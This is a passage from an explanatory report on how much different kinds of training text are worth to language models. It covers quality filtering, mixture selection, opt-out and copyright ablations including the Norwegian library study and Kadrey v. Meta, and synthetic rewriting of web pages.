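The idea that a smaller, better dataset could beat a larger one predates these corpora. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* that pruning a dataset could make loss fall faster than the power law it normally follows as data grows. Li and colleagues later ran what was then the largest public comparison of selection methods for web text. They fixed the model, training procedure and number of training tokens, and changed only the dataset. Their 416 experiments drew on a pool of 240 trillion tokens.

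The best method was a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of what they wanted, namely instructions with answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where users explain things in plain language. The other half were ordinary web pages. The table shows scores on the same 22 tasks for models with 7 billion parameters.

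| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, a public dataset filtered by rules only | 36.9 |
| Top 20% by the classifier | 38.7 |
| Top 15% by the classifier | 39.8 |
| Top 10% by the classifier | 41.0 |
| Top 10% by a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia | 35.7 |

A stricter cut-off helped, but the choice of examples mattered more. Selecting the pages that most resemble Wikipedia gave a lower score than RefinedWeb, which uses no classifier. Discarding 90 percent of the readable text therefore helps only if the developer knows what to keep, and Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking good training text.

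The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of those tokens scored 50.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects where guessing gives 25 percent. The similarly sized version of Meta's Llama 2 had scored 45.8 percent after training on 2 trillion tokens, about seven times as many.

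Penedo and colleagues selected for educational value instead. They had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and told it to focus on primary and middle school level so that it would not simply favour technical papers. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings, ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb dataset, and kept pages rated 3 or higher. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. Models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 37 percent on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu and 33 percent with FineWeb. On ARC, a set of science questions, they scored 57 and 46 percent.

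One of their results converts easily into compute. With FineWeb-Edu, the model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. With Matrix, the next-best open dataset on this test, it needed about 300 billion. At six operations per parameter per token,

- FineWeb-Edu: 6 × 1.71 billion × 38 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 operations
- Matrix: 6 × 1.71 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

The better dataset saves 87 percent of the compute, or roughly 2,700 processor hours at the speed that Li and colleagues report for a model of similar size (about 10^18 operations an hour on one H100 graphics processor). Sorting takes much less time. Rating all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours, so rating the 440 billion or so needed to find 38 billion educational tokens takes about 175 hours. The saving would probably be smaller on other tests, because MMLU consists of exam questions, which are close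 to what the filter selects for, and a score of 33.6 percent is not far above guessing.

Both datasets are still in use. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of about 450 billion tokens that draws on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu and relies on their filters. Newer methods have refined the sorting without changing the basic finding. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. The selection also seemed to beat the FineWeb-Edu method, but the two used different models to rate pages, so it is unclear which part of the method produced the improvement. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a method that still uses general quality filters, such as FineWeb-Edu's, and then selects samples by their estimated influence on particular abilities.

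Developers disagree about how strictly to filter. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) removes only about 3 percent of an English corpus that other filters have already cleaned.

### Choosing the mixture

After sorting, developers decide how much of each topic and source to use. For Olmo 3, they trained many models with just 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and measured every model on a range of tasks. *Olmix* (2026) sets out the formula they fitted to the results:

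predicted loss on task i = c_i + exp(a_i1 × p_1 + a_i2 × p_2 + … + a_im × p_m)

Here p_1 to p_m are the shares of the m topics or sources in the mixture, c_i is the loss that no mixture can remove, and the coefficients describe how much each source helps with the task. If software pages have a coefficient of −2 for a coding task and travel pages have 0, moving 10 percent of the mixture from travel to software multiplies the removable part of the loss by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The developers look for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss over all tasks.

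The best mixture for Olmo 3 contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, it lowered the loss on 41 of 54 tasks and raised it only slightly on the other 13.

The developers also weighted text unequally in the final corpus. They used a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and code about three times, but only two thirds of the available tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Within a web topic, they could repeat the best pages up to seven times and drop the worst. In their experiments, this worked better than keeping one copy of every page above a single quality cut-off.

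### Quality for what purpose?

All these methods favor text that raises scores on a chosen set of tests. When the Olmo 3 developers gave more weight to tests of coding, mathematics or general questions, the procedure produced a different mixture each time. A page that one team throws away may therefore be useful to a team that chose different tests.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours education, history and politics over business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but are worse at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and web text in general. Penedo and colleagues chose the classifier's cut-off partly because it gave the best balance between exam-style tests and others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Soldaini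 and colleagues object to the word "quality" because they consider the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

Soldaini and colleagues also have evidence that pages can rate well on one measure of quality without rating better on another. One common tool sorts pages into high, medium and low quality by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. When the researchers used rules to filter out badly formed text, the proportions of the three groups did not change, so pages that resemble Wikipedia were no cleaner than the rest by the standard of those rules.

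Filtering may also improve a model only on the benchmarks used to test it. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues, who found that selecting data with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on text that counts as high-quality. They also cite Leo Gao, who found in 2021 that very strict filtering can make models worse. The benchmark gains still matter, since answering exam questions is a real ability. But a claim that 1 percent of the web holds most of the value applies only to value as measured by a few dozen benchmarks, most of them in English.

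### Why the best cut-off depends on compute

The scaling law from the first section counts tokens without regard to quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term Q:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

Q is 1 for a clean corpus and falls towards 0 as the corpus gets worse. To fit the formula, they trained small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text. They damaged up to half of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. A corpus with a quarter of its documents damaged had a Q of 0.75. The fit gave b = 0.396 and g = 0.401.

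Because the two exponents are almost equal, halving the quality harms a model about as much as halving the number of tokens. The ratio g/b converts quality into tokens. For web text it is about 1, so the damaged documents were worth almost nothing to these models, although half of their tokens were intact. Subramanyam and colleagues take g being well below 1 as a sign that models tolerate damaged text, but b is about as far below 1, so g alone doesn't show this. In a second experiment, on translation, the ratio was about 0.7, so a corpus with half of its sentence pairs damaged was worth as much as a clean one 62 percent of its size. Random damage is easy to measure, but it only roughly approximates the flaws of a dull or badly written page.

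A fixed Q also cannot capture how good text loses value with repetition. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this with models that match images to captions. They ranked 128 million image-caption pairs and divided the best 40 percent into four groups. In their formula, the error falls in proportion to n^b, where n is the number of pairs seen so far and b is negative. The best group had b = −0.18 and the fourth −0.10, so the best reduces the error faster. With repetition, b shrinks towards zero:

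b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is a half-life that differs between groups. With a half-life of five repetitions, for instance, the best group would fall from −0.18 to −0.10 after just over four. Goyal and colleagues found that, after four passes, the best group was indeed worth less than the fourth group was on its first.

The best cut-off therefore depends on the training budget. For recognising everyday objects in photographs, the best choice under their formula was the top 10 percent for up to 100 million pairs seen in training, the top 20 percent for up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the tenth of the pool kept by a popular filter scored 7.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the unfiltered pool after 128 million pairs, but lower after 450 million. By then it had seen each selected pair about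 35 times. Developers of language models seldom repeat text that often, so this reversal does not apply directly to their models.

Mohri and colleagues looked for the same reversal in language models and found it. They took random samples of Common Crawl, applied five filters of different strictness, and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters until they stopped improving or the compute ran out. On a sample of 670 million tokens, filtered text was better for small models and short runs. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, even though the evaluation text was fairly clean and included FineWeb-Edu. Models of that size even benefited from additional documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris"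 close together.

The strictest filter kept only 2.1 percent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so it unsurprisingly did worse on such a small sample. The comparison with RefinedWeb's rules, which keep 13 percent, is more informative and uses samples of up to 10 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data overtook one trained on filtered data after about one pass through the unfiltered sample when that sample had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion, and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered crawl would produce the better model at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The full crawl is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, so the estimate could easily be far off.

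The reversal means that a strict filter picks out the text most worth training on when compute is limited. A model can still learn from the rejected pages, and a developer with enough compute would want to include many of them. Patel and Han similarly suggested that large models gain less from careful selection.

### Do small models pick the right data for large ones?

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models, and developers also use small models to choose data for large ones. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the models its developers used to help choose its mix of training data.

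In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small models can predict how training data affects large ones. They trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared the losses. The larger models took 175 times as much compute. On four of six test sets, the small models' losses explained at least 97 percent of the variation in the large models' losses. The figure was 89 percent for the Pile, a varied collection of text, and 65 percent for SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages. Small models were useful even on tests where they did no better than guessing, because their loss still varied with the training data. Models trained with 370 times less compute than the large ones gave poor predictions on two of the six test sets.

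Li and colleagues found similar agreement with larger models. Across ten selection methods, the scores of 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with those of 3-billion-parameter models. Researchers can therefore use a small model to choose a good dataset for a large one, as long as the two train in much the same way.

That condition fails when the large model has to repeat its data many times. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a model with 15 million parameters did better with four of the five filters than with the unfiltered sample, and that ranking showed no sign of reversing. A developer who relied on that result would have filtered strictly for the 1-billion-parameter model too, which would have been a mistake on a long enough training run. Small models thus tend to make value look more concentrated than it is for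 large models with ample compute.

### Whose text survives?

Filtering shows that value per token is very uneven, even among readable English pages, but it provides little evidence about whether a few owners hold most of the valuable pages. A classifier that scores pages only by their words could select a million pages from a single website or from a million different ones.

Developers usually sort the surviving text by topic and quality, not by website, so the evidence on ownership is thin. An owner would need over 31 million documents to hold 1 percent of the web documents in the final Olmo 3 mixture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large web crawls favour wikis, news sites, blogs and other places where users publish. But a large presence in a crawl does not guarantee value. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual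 model, reports that a review of the 300 most frequent web domains in each language found unsafe material and poor machine translations.

Selecting prominent pages did not help either. Li and colleagues tried keeping only the 20 percent of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is. The resulting model scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without this selection and 30.2 with their word-based classifier. If the value lay mainly in the best-known websites, one would expect selecting by PageRank to raise the score.

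Platforms hold larger shares than ordinary websites. In the Dolma corpus, which has 3.1 trillion tokens, GitHub supplied 13 percent, Reddit 3 percent and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.1 percent. These shares reflect what Soldaini and colleagues chose to collect, and they measure volume rather than value. Reddit may matter more than its volume suggests, because posts from one of its forums served as examples of good text for the classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and Olmo 3. Of the 100 billion tokens that Olmo 3 was trained on after pretraining, 5.9 percent were quiz questions that a model generated from Reddit posts. GitHub has less control over this data than its share suggests, because programmers own the code and the Software Heritage archive holds copies of much of it.

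Li and colleagues also tested whether well-filtered web text could replace collections with a reputation for quality. They swapped a third of the web text in several datasets for Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts. This raised the score by 2.2 points for the weakest web dataset and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Adding these collections no longer helped once the web text was good enough. However, the tests mostly measured language understanding, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics, where specialised collections are likely to matter most.

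## What does a model lose when books, news or opted-out websites are removed?

A small model loses almost nothing on general benchmarks when its developer removes the websites that refuse AI crawlers, and almost nothing more when the developer also removes over a thousand news publishers. Losses appear in medicine, in knowledge specific to the removed text, and in Norwegian, where a developer has less other text to use instead. These findings come from ablations, in which researchers train a model with and without some of the data and compare the results. Unlike influence scores, an ablation directly measures the marginal value of a whole group of texts, but retraining is expensive, so most of the models are small.

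### Websites that refuse crawlers

Websites can opt out of AI data collection through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) what they may fetch. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer loses by respecting these opt-outs. Their measure, the data compliance gap, is the difference in performance between a model trained on all pages and an otherwise identical model trained without the opted-out ones.

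Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages described above. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt when it visits, but many sites added their refusals later, so the researchers checked the rules as of January 2025. They made a second corpus by dropping the sites that refused crawlers on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. For a third corpus, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4 percent. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each corpus and gave all three models ten standard tests. The table shows seven of the tests and the averages.

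| Test | Guessing | All pages | Without opted-out sites | Also without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC, easier questions | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
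| Average of all ten | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

On the published averages, the model that respected opt-outs did slightly better than the one trained on all pages. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Removing news and medical sites has no obvious reason to raise that score by five points, and the model trained on all pages scored barely above chance. Without Winogrande, the order reverses. (The third model's published average of 42.6 also seems slightly off, since its ten scores average 42.75.) On the harder ARC questions, the model with the least varied corpus came first. Differences of this size are probably noise, so the averages are not good evidence of either a gain or a loss.

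Several of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. All three models scored close to chance on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and only about seven points above chance on MMLU, the test that depends most on school and university knowledge. If a model has learned little about a subject, removing the textbooks can't lower its score much. The models did much better than chance on the easier ARC questions and HellaSwag, so those tests are more informative, and the models' scores on them differed by at most 0.9 points.

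Fan and colleagues' experiment also tests whether the opted-out pages were better than their replacements, not the effect of having less text. Every model read 100 billion tokens, and the corpus without opted-out sites still held 4.5 trillion, so other educational pages replaced the missing ones. By the scaling law from the first section, shrinking a corpus from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.0015. The opted-out pages were apparently no better than their replacements for general knowledge. Removing them also barely changed the mix of topics, leaving slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogging.

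### Copies stay behind

The effect is small partly because an opt-out removes a website but not any copies of its text elsewhere. In the full corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from nytimes.com. Removing opted-out sites, including nytimes.com, lowered this to 0.267 percent, about three quarters of the earlier rate. Some of the remaining matches were on blogs that had republished whole articles. For the medical news site medicalxpress.com, the rate fell only from 0.702 to 0.637 percent, partly because the site itself republishes material from universities and news agencies.

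Facts spread from one source to others even more easily than wording does. Fan and colleagues tested for gaps in particular kinds of knowledge with a separate set of factual questions. They expected a model trained without news to do worse on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, but found no drop in either, even without the 1,158 publishers. The model without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites had supplied many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

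Removing news or opted-out websites did reduce knowledge of specific events. Fan and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in New York Times articles. The model trained on all pages answered 28.9 percent correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for the one trained without opted-out sites and 27.3 percent for the one trained without news. Guessing would give 25 percent, so each drop, though small in points, is more than a third of the first model's margin over guessing.

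OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 89.8 percent of the same questions without being shown the articles. Some of its correct answers may come from ruling out implausible options, and some from other outlets' coverage of the same events. Even so, the small models had learned only a small part of the knowledge tested, so the experiment can't show how much of it a frontier model would lose. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too small to show the full gap.

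### The exception in medicine

For specialised subjects, Fan and colleagues used a test that required less training. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the opted-out pages from one field. Adding medical pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news pages raised some scores on news-related questions and lowered others. Adding mathematics and science pages did not improve the score on a test of school science.

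The medical gap is the clearest in the study, but it is modest. The mathematics and science pages raised the score on the same set of claims to 45.6, a change that Fan and colleagues treat as noise, and the medical gain is only about twice as large. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, the medical pages raised the score on the claims by 0.6 points and did not help on PubMedQA.

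A few medical sites also hold a lot of text. Among the 50 domains that lost the most pages, the nine medical ones, such as WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA Network, had about 10 billion tokens. The ten news domains, which included the BBC, the New York Times and the Guardian, had about 1 billion. Refusal by a group like the nine medical sites is therefore more likely to hurt a general model than refusal by the newspapers that dominate the public argument. But 10 billion tokens are only about 0.2 percent of the corpus, and much medical knowledge is also available from open-access journals.

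In September 2025, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, a larger model that respects opt-outs. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with opt-outs applied retroactively. It was comparable to other fully open models but well behind the leading commercial models of the time. Much of that gap could come from differences in compute and post-training. Isolating the effect of the opt-outs would require an otherwise identical model trained with the excluded pages. Apertus does show that developers can respect opt-outs and still build a large, useful model.

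### Text that anyone may use

A stricter approach is to train only on text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, US patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia, open-source code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They left out text written by models because it is legally unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

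Kandpal and colleagues first compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. FineWeb, which is ordinary web text, gave the best scores on most tests. A filtered version of the Common Pile was best on MMLU and ARC, but clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag. The researchers cite other work linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, hobbies and sport, which are rare in openly licensed text. So the hardest material to replace here was ordinary people's writing about their daily lives, which belongs to millions of owners.

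They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first did better on more than half of the tests than older models of the same size and token count, including Meta's first Llama. It was especially strong at code. The second was competitive with Llama 2, even though some sources were repeated up to 16 times in its training. At this scale, then, a developer could leave out nearly all of the unlicensed web and still match a model trained on it.

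Those rivals came out in 2023 and 2024, however, and newer models were available by the time Comma appeared. Kandpal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, which beat Comma on most tests. Qwen3 was trained on at least 18 times as many tokens as Comma, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of longer training. But the size of the open collection would make it hard to match that amount of training. The collection holds about 2 trillion tokens, so developers would have to train on it about 18 times over, and a model learns less from each additional pass.

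Openly licensed text is much scarcer in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text to date, with 155 billion tokens. Almost four fifths of it comes from historical newspaper archives and a collection of public-domain literature, and only 0.5 percent is scientific text. A model could learn German from this collection, but its training data would contain far more about the nineteenth century than about current medicine or law.

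The two definitions of compliant data, open licensing and respect for opt-outs, also exclude different sources. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange because of its robots.txt, while Kandpal and colleagues included its users' posts, which carry an open licence.

### Norway's books and newspapers

Publishers are more likely to be hard to replace in a smaller language. In 2023, Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers used their works to train language models, and the Ministry of Culture asked the National Library to find out what those works contribute. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of all newspapers published in the country. With the rights holders' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used this archive to train models with 7 billion parameters for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material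 on Large Language Models*.

The researchers built a base corpus of 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. They trained one model on each corpus and scored both models on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped into nine skills worth up to 100 points each. They also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on various parts of the publishers' collection.

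| Training | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | 414.0 | |
| Extended corpus | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, then non-fiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Base, then books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |

These gains are much larger than any Fan and colleagues found for news, but they overstate what the publishers' works contributed. The extended corpus has twice as many words as the base corpus, but over a third of the added text is web text, Wikipedia and code, which de la Rosa and colleagues included to keep the balance between languages. They also compared the models that had further training with a base model that had none, so part of each gain could come from the extra training steps. The differences between newspapers, books and fiction are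 more reliable, because those models all had the same number of extra steps.

The newspaper model's gain comes from only two of the nine skills. Its score rose from 38 to 58 for Norwegian grammar and usage, and from 42 to 53 for translation. Those rises add up to 31 points, more than the total gain of 26, so the other seven skills together got slightly worse. World knowledge hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to write correct Norwegian from the newspapers, but rather little about Norway. That fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that removing news did not hurt factual knowledge. Any large body of edited prose might have improved the model's Norwegian in the same way.

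De la Rosa and colleagues found that two cheaper changes improved the base model about as much as adding the publishers' material did. The first was to train it on nearly 5,000 instructions from research assistants, which raised its score to 445.4, above the extended model's score without them. The extended model also improved with the instructions, but its lead shrank from 28 points to 13. The second was to start from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mainly on English, instead of from random parameters. The base corpus then gave a score of 480.3 and the extended corpus 483.0, so the publishers' material added only 0.6 percent.

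De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind made little difference. Or it may have been trained on similar material, possibly including some of the same works, though its developer has not disclosed the training data. The works are replaceable if the first explanation is right, but if the second is, they still matter and the developer already has them. The experiment cannot show which is right, and de la Rosa and colleagues regret not having used a model with documented training data.

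The team also ran an unplanned ablation. After seeing the results, some rights holders asked for a new interpretation of the agreements that covered part of the base corpus, and the team could no longer publish its models. It removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained replacements. These performed as well as the originals, even though the project's main finding was that publishers' material helps.

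### What the tests say about fiction

Fiction was the only category in the table that lowered the Norwegian model's score. Meta got a similar result in 2022, when it tested a large collection of pirated fiction. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a filing by the writers who sued the company, quotes an internal message: "the upside from using these is negligible". Meta nevertheless used books from the same pirate library in 2023.

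Neither result shows that novels are worthless as training data, because few of the tests measure the skills that novels teach best. The Norwegian model trained on fiction scored highest for varied and readable text (64.3, compared with 59.7 for the base model). De la Rosa and colleagues say their field needs new tests for creative writing and understanding a plot.

The models in these experiments also read text in pieces so short that the main advantage Meta saw in books could hardly have shown up. Meta's engineers wanted books largely because they are long and consistent, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). A model that trains on books can learn to handle long documents and to remember what came earlier in a conversation. But the Norwegian models read at most 2,048 tokens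 at a time, so a book of 100,000 tokens was split into about 49 pieces. The models of Fan and colleagues and of Kandpal and colleagues read 4,096 tokens at a time.

### Why obscure books matter more to themselves

Commercial models are far larger than these, but outsiders cannot retrain them with and without a book. In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), the economists Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj used a natural experiment instead. Some developers trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes some titles but not other, similar ones. Jia and Nagaraj showed commercial models short passages from 12,916 books, with a character's name blanked out, and asked for the name. Because the books in Books3 might differ from the rest in other ways, the economists used the pattern of publication years in the collection to isolate the effect of inclusion.

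The models were better at filling in names from books that were in Books3, and the effect was larger for less popular titles. This is probably because a model can also learn the names in a famous novel from reviews, summaries, study guides and quotations, so the novel itself adds little. For a little-known novel, the text may be the only source. If so, the least popular titles are the hardest to replace, but users are also least likely to ask about them.

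The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that recalling names is a narrow test. A model that cannot name the innkeeper in an obscure thriller may write, reason and summarise just as well as one that can. Jia and Nagaraj's result is good evidence that access to a book affects what large commercial models can recall about it, and that the effect depends on what other text about the book they were trained on. But it shows little about how much the book improves the models for any other purpose. The New York Times questions have the same limitation, since they test recall of certain articles.

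### One book and all books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen writers sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta argued that a single book changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, which is no more than noise. But in experiments disclosed in the case, adding books as a category raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by about 4.5 to 6 percent.

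A single book can have no measurable effect even if books as a class matter. Suppose the class contains a million books that contribute equally and together raise the score by 5 percent. Each book then adds 0.000005 percent. A test that cannot detect anything below 0.06 percent would miss this effect, because that threshold is 12,000 times as large. We would therefore expect the same single-book result whether books as a class are valuable or useless, so it can't help decide between the two.

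Overlap between books is a second way to reconcile the figures. Suppose that a fact appears in 20 books, and a model learns it as long as it reads at least one of them. If a developer removes books at random, the chance of losing the fact depends on the share removed:

- with half of the books removed, 0.5^20, or about one in a million
- with 90 percent removed, 0.9^20, or about 12 percent
- with 99 percent removed, 0.99^20, or about 82 percent

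If each author's books contributed equally and independently, half of the authors could remove half of the benefit by withdrawing. With this much overlap, they would remove almost none of it, and nearly all authors would have to withdraw together before the model got noticeably worse. The two figures from the case are consistent with either account. Telling them apart would require retraining the model separately with a tenth, a half and nine tenths of the books removed, and neither figure comes from such an experiment.

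The BoolQ figure also needs some caution because it comes from one benchmark, and people who choose among many benchmarks can usually find one where the score changed. Meta found a negligible benefit in an earlier test with fiction, so the gain may depend heavily on the kind of book.

In the case, Meta argued that it needed to copy whole books to train Llama, but also that no particular book was worth anything to it. The writers' lawyers argued that books are prized training data, but also that Meta could have managed without pirated ones, because it had built models without them and the books had only made Llama "marginally better". Each side's two claims are consistent if books are valuable as a class but individually replaceable.

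Meta's staff also weighed marginal value when deciding which books to license. In 2023, while considering a deal with one publisher, they compared its catalogue with the books they had already downloaded from a pirate library. They found about 90 percent of the catalogue there and dropped the deal. The publisher's books may have been as useful for training as anyone's, but a licence would have added only the missing tenth. In 2024, staff planned to approach only the publishers with the most books missing from Meta's collection.

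### Who belongs to the group?

If a single book is worth close to nothing to a model but all books together have substantial value, the measured value of books depends on how many are removed. The computer scientist Nick Vincent argues that no purely technical method can determine the right group size. An ablation or an influence function can estimate what a model would lose without a given set of texts, but it can't determine whether the relevant set is one novel, everything by one author, a publisher's catalogue, all Norwegian newspapers or all books.

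The argument seems right, because the choice of unit depends on who can act together, and contracts, law and organisation determine that. The thirteen writers held rights in a few dozen or so of the millions of books that Meta downloaded, and the case was not a class action, so neither a figure for all books nor a figure for one book described what they could withhold. The natural unit for a publisher that controls AI rights to its whole catalogue would be that catalogue, but many publishers do not have those rights, which often stay with the individual authors.

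The choice of which sites to remove can also determine the result. Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had refused crawlers by January 2025. These sites had not coordinated, and many of their competitors still allowed crawling, so plenty of substitutes remained in the corpus. Adding the 1,158 news publishers to the removed group made it larger and more uniform, but the corpus still contained blogs that copy newspapers and encyclopedias that summarise them. An experiment that also removed those copies and summaries would measure the value of the news itself, although no publisher could withdraw them all.

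## Can synthetic data replace the human writing it is made from?

Synthetic text can replace much of the web text in a training corpus, and models often improve as a result. It is much worse at supplying facts that the human text did not contain. A developer can turn one encyclopedia article into a hundred useful exercises, but needs another article to teach the model about a different subject.

Developers already use synthetic data on a very large scale. In *K2-Horizon*, four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion, almost half, were synthetic. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model Trinity Large. The full mixture held 20 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share was probably about 40 percent.

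### Four ways to make training text

In rewriting, a model converts an existing document into another form, such as a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the document. Nearly all of DatologyAI's synthetic text is made this way, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages.

A model can also write from a prompt that contains only a topic or an outline. The facts then come from what the model remembers of its training data, so human writing still supplies them indirectly. *K2-Horizon* describes generating 259 million programming tasks from prompts that combined randomly chosen concepts and other attributes, with 66 billion possible combinations. The prompts were varied this much because synthetic text easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns.

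Some developers keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a test of whether a program runs. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97 percent. If a checker throws away the wrong ones, the remaining text is more accurate than the model that wrote it. (Reinforcement learning on graded tasks uses the same kind of checker.)

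For pretraining, *K2-Horizon* mostly skipped such checks. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, and that discarding it would also make the corpus less varied. It removed only texts with widespread damage, such as those that broke off early or repeated endlessly.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can involve rewriting, prompting or checking, but the developer uses it to capture the stronger model's ability, so a weaker generator would not work.

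### Rewriting a web page, step by step

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* describes how Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) built FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens.

1. They took pages from FineWeb, the filtered web dataset described earlier.
2. They wrote instructions for four formats: a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, and a step-by-step tutorial.
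3. They had SmolLM2, an open model with just 1.7 billion parameters, rewrite the pages in these formats. This produced 1.35 billion texts.
4. For training, they mixed the new texts with original web pages of high quality.

A page about a bakery that uses 40 kilograms of flour a day might become a problem about how much flour it needs in a week. The problem still contains the fact about the bakery, and it also trains the model to multiply.

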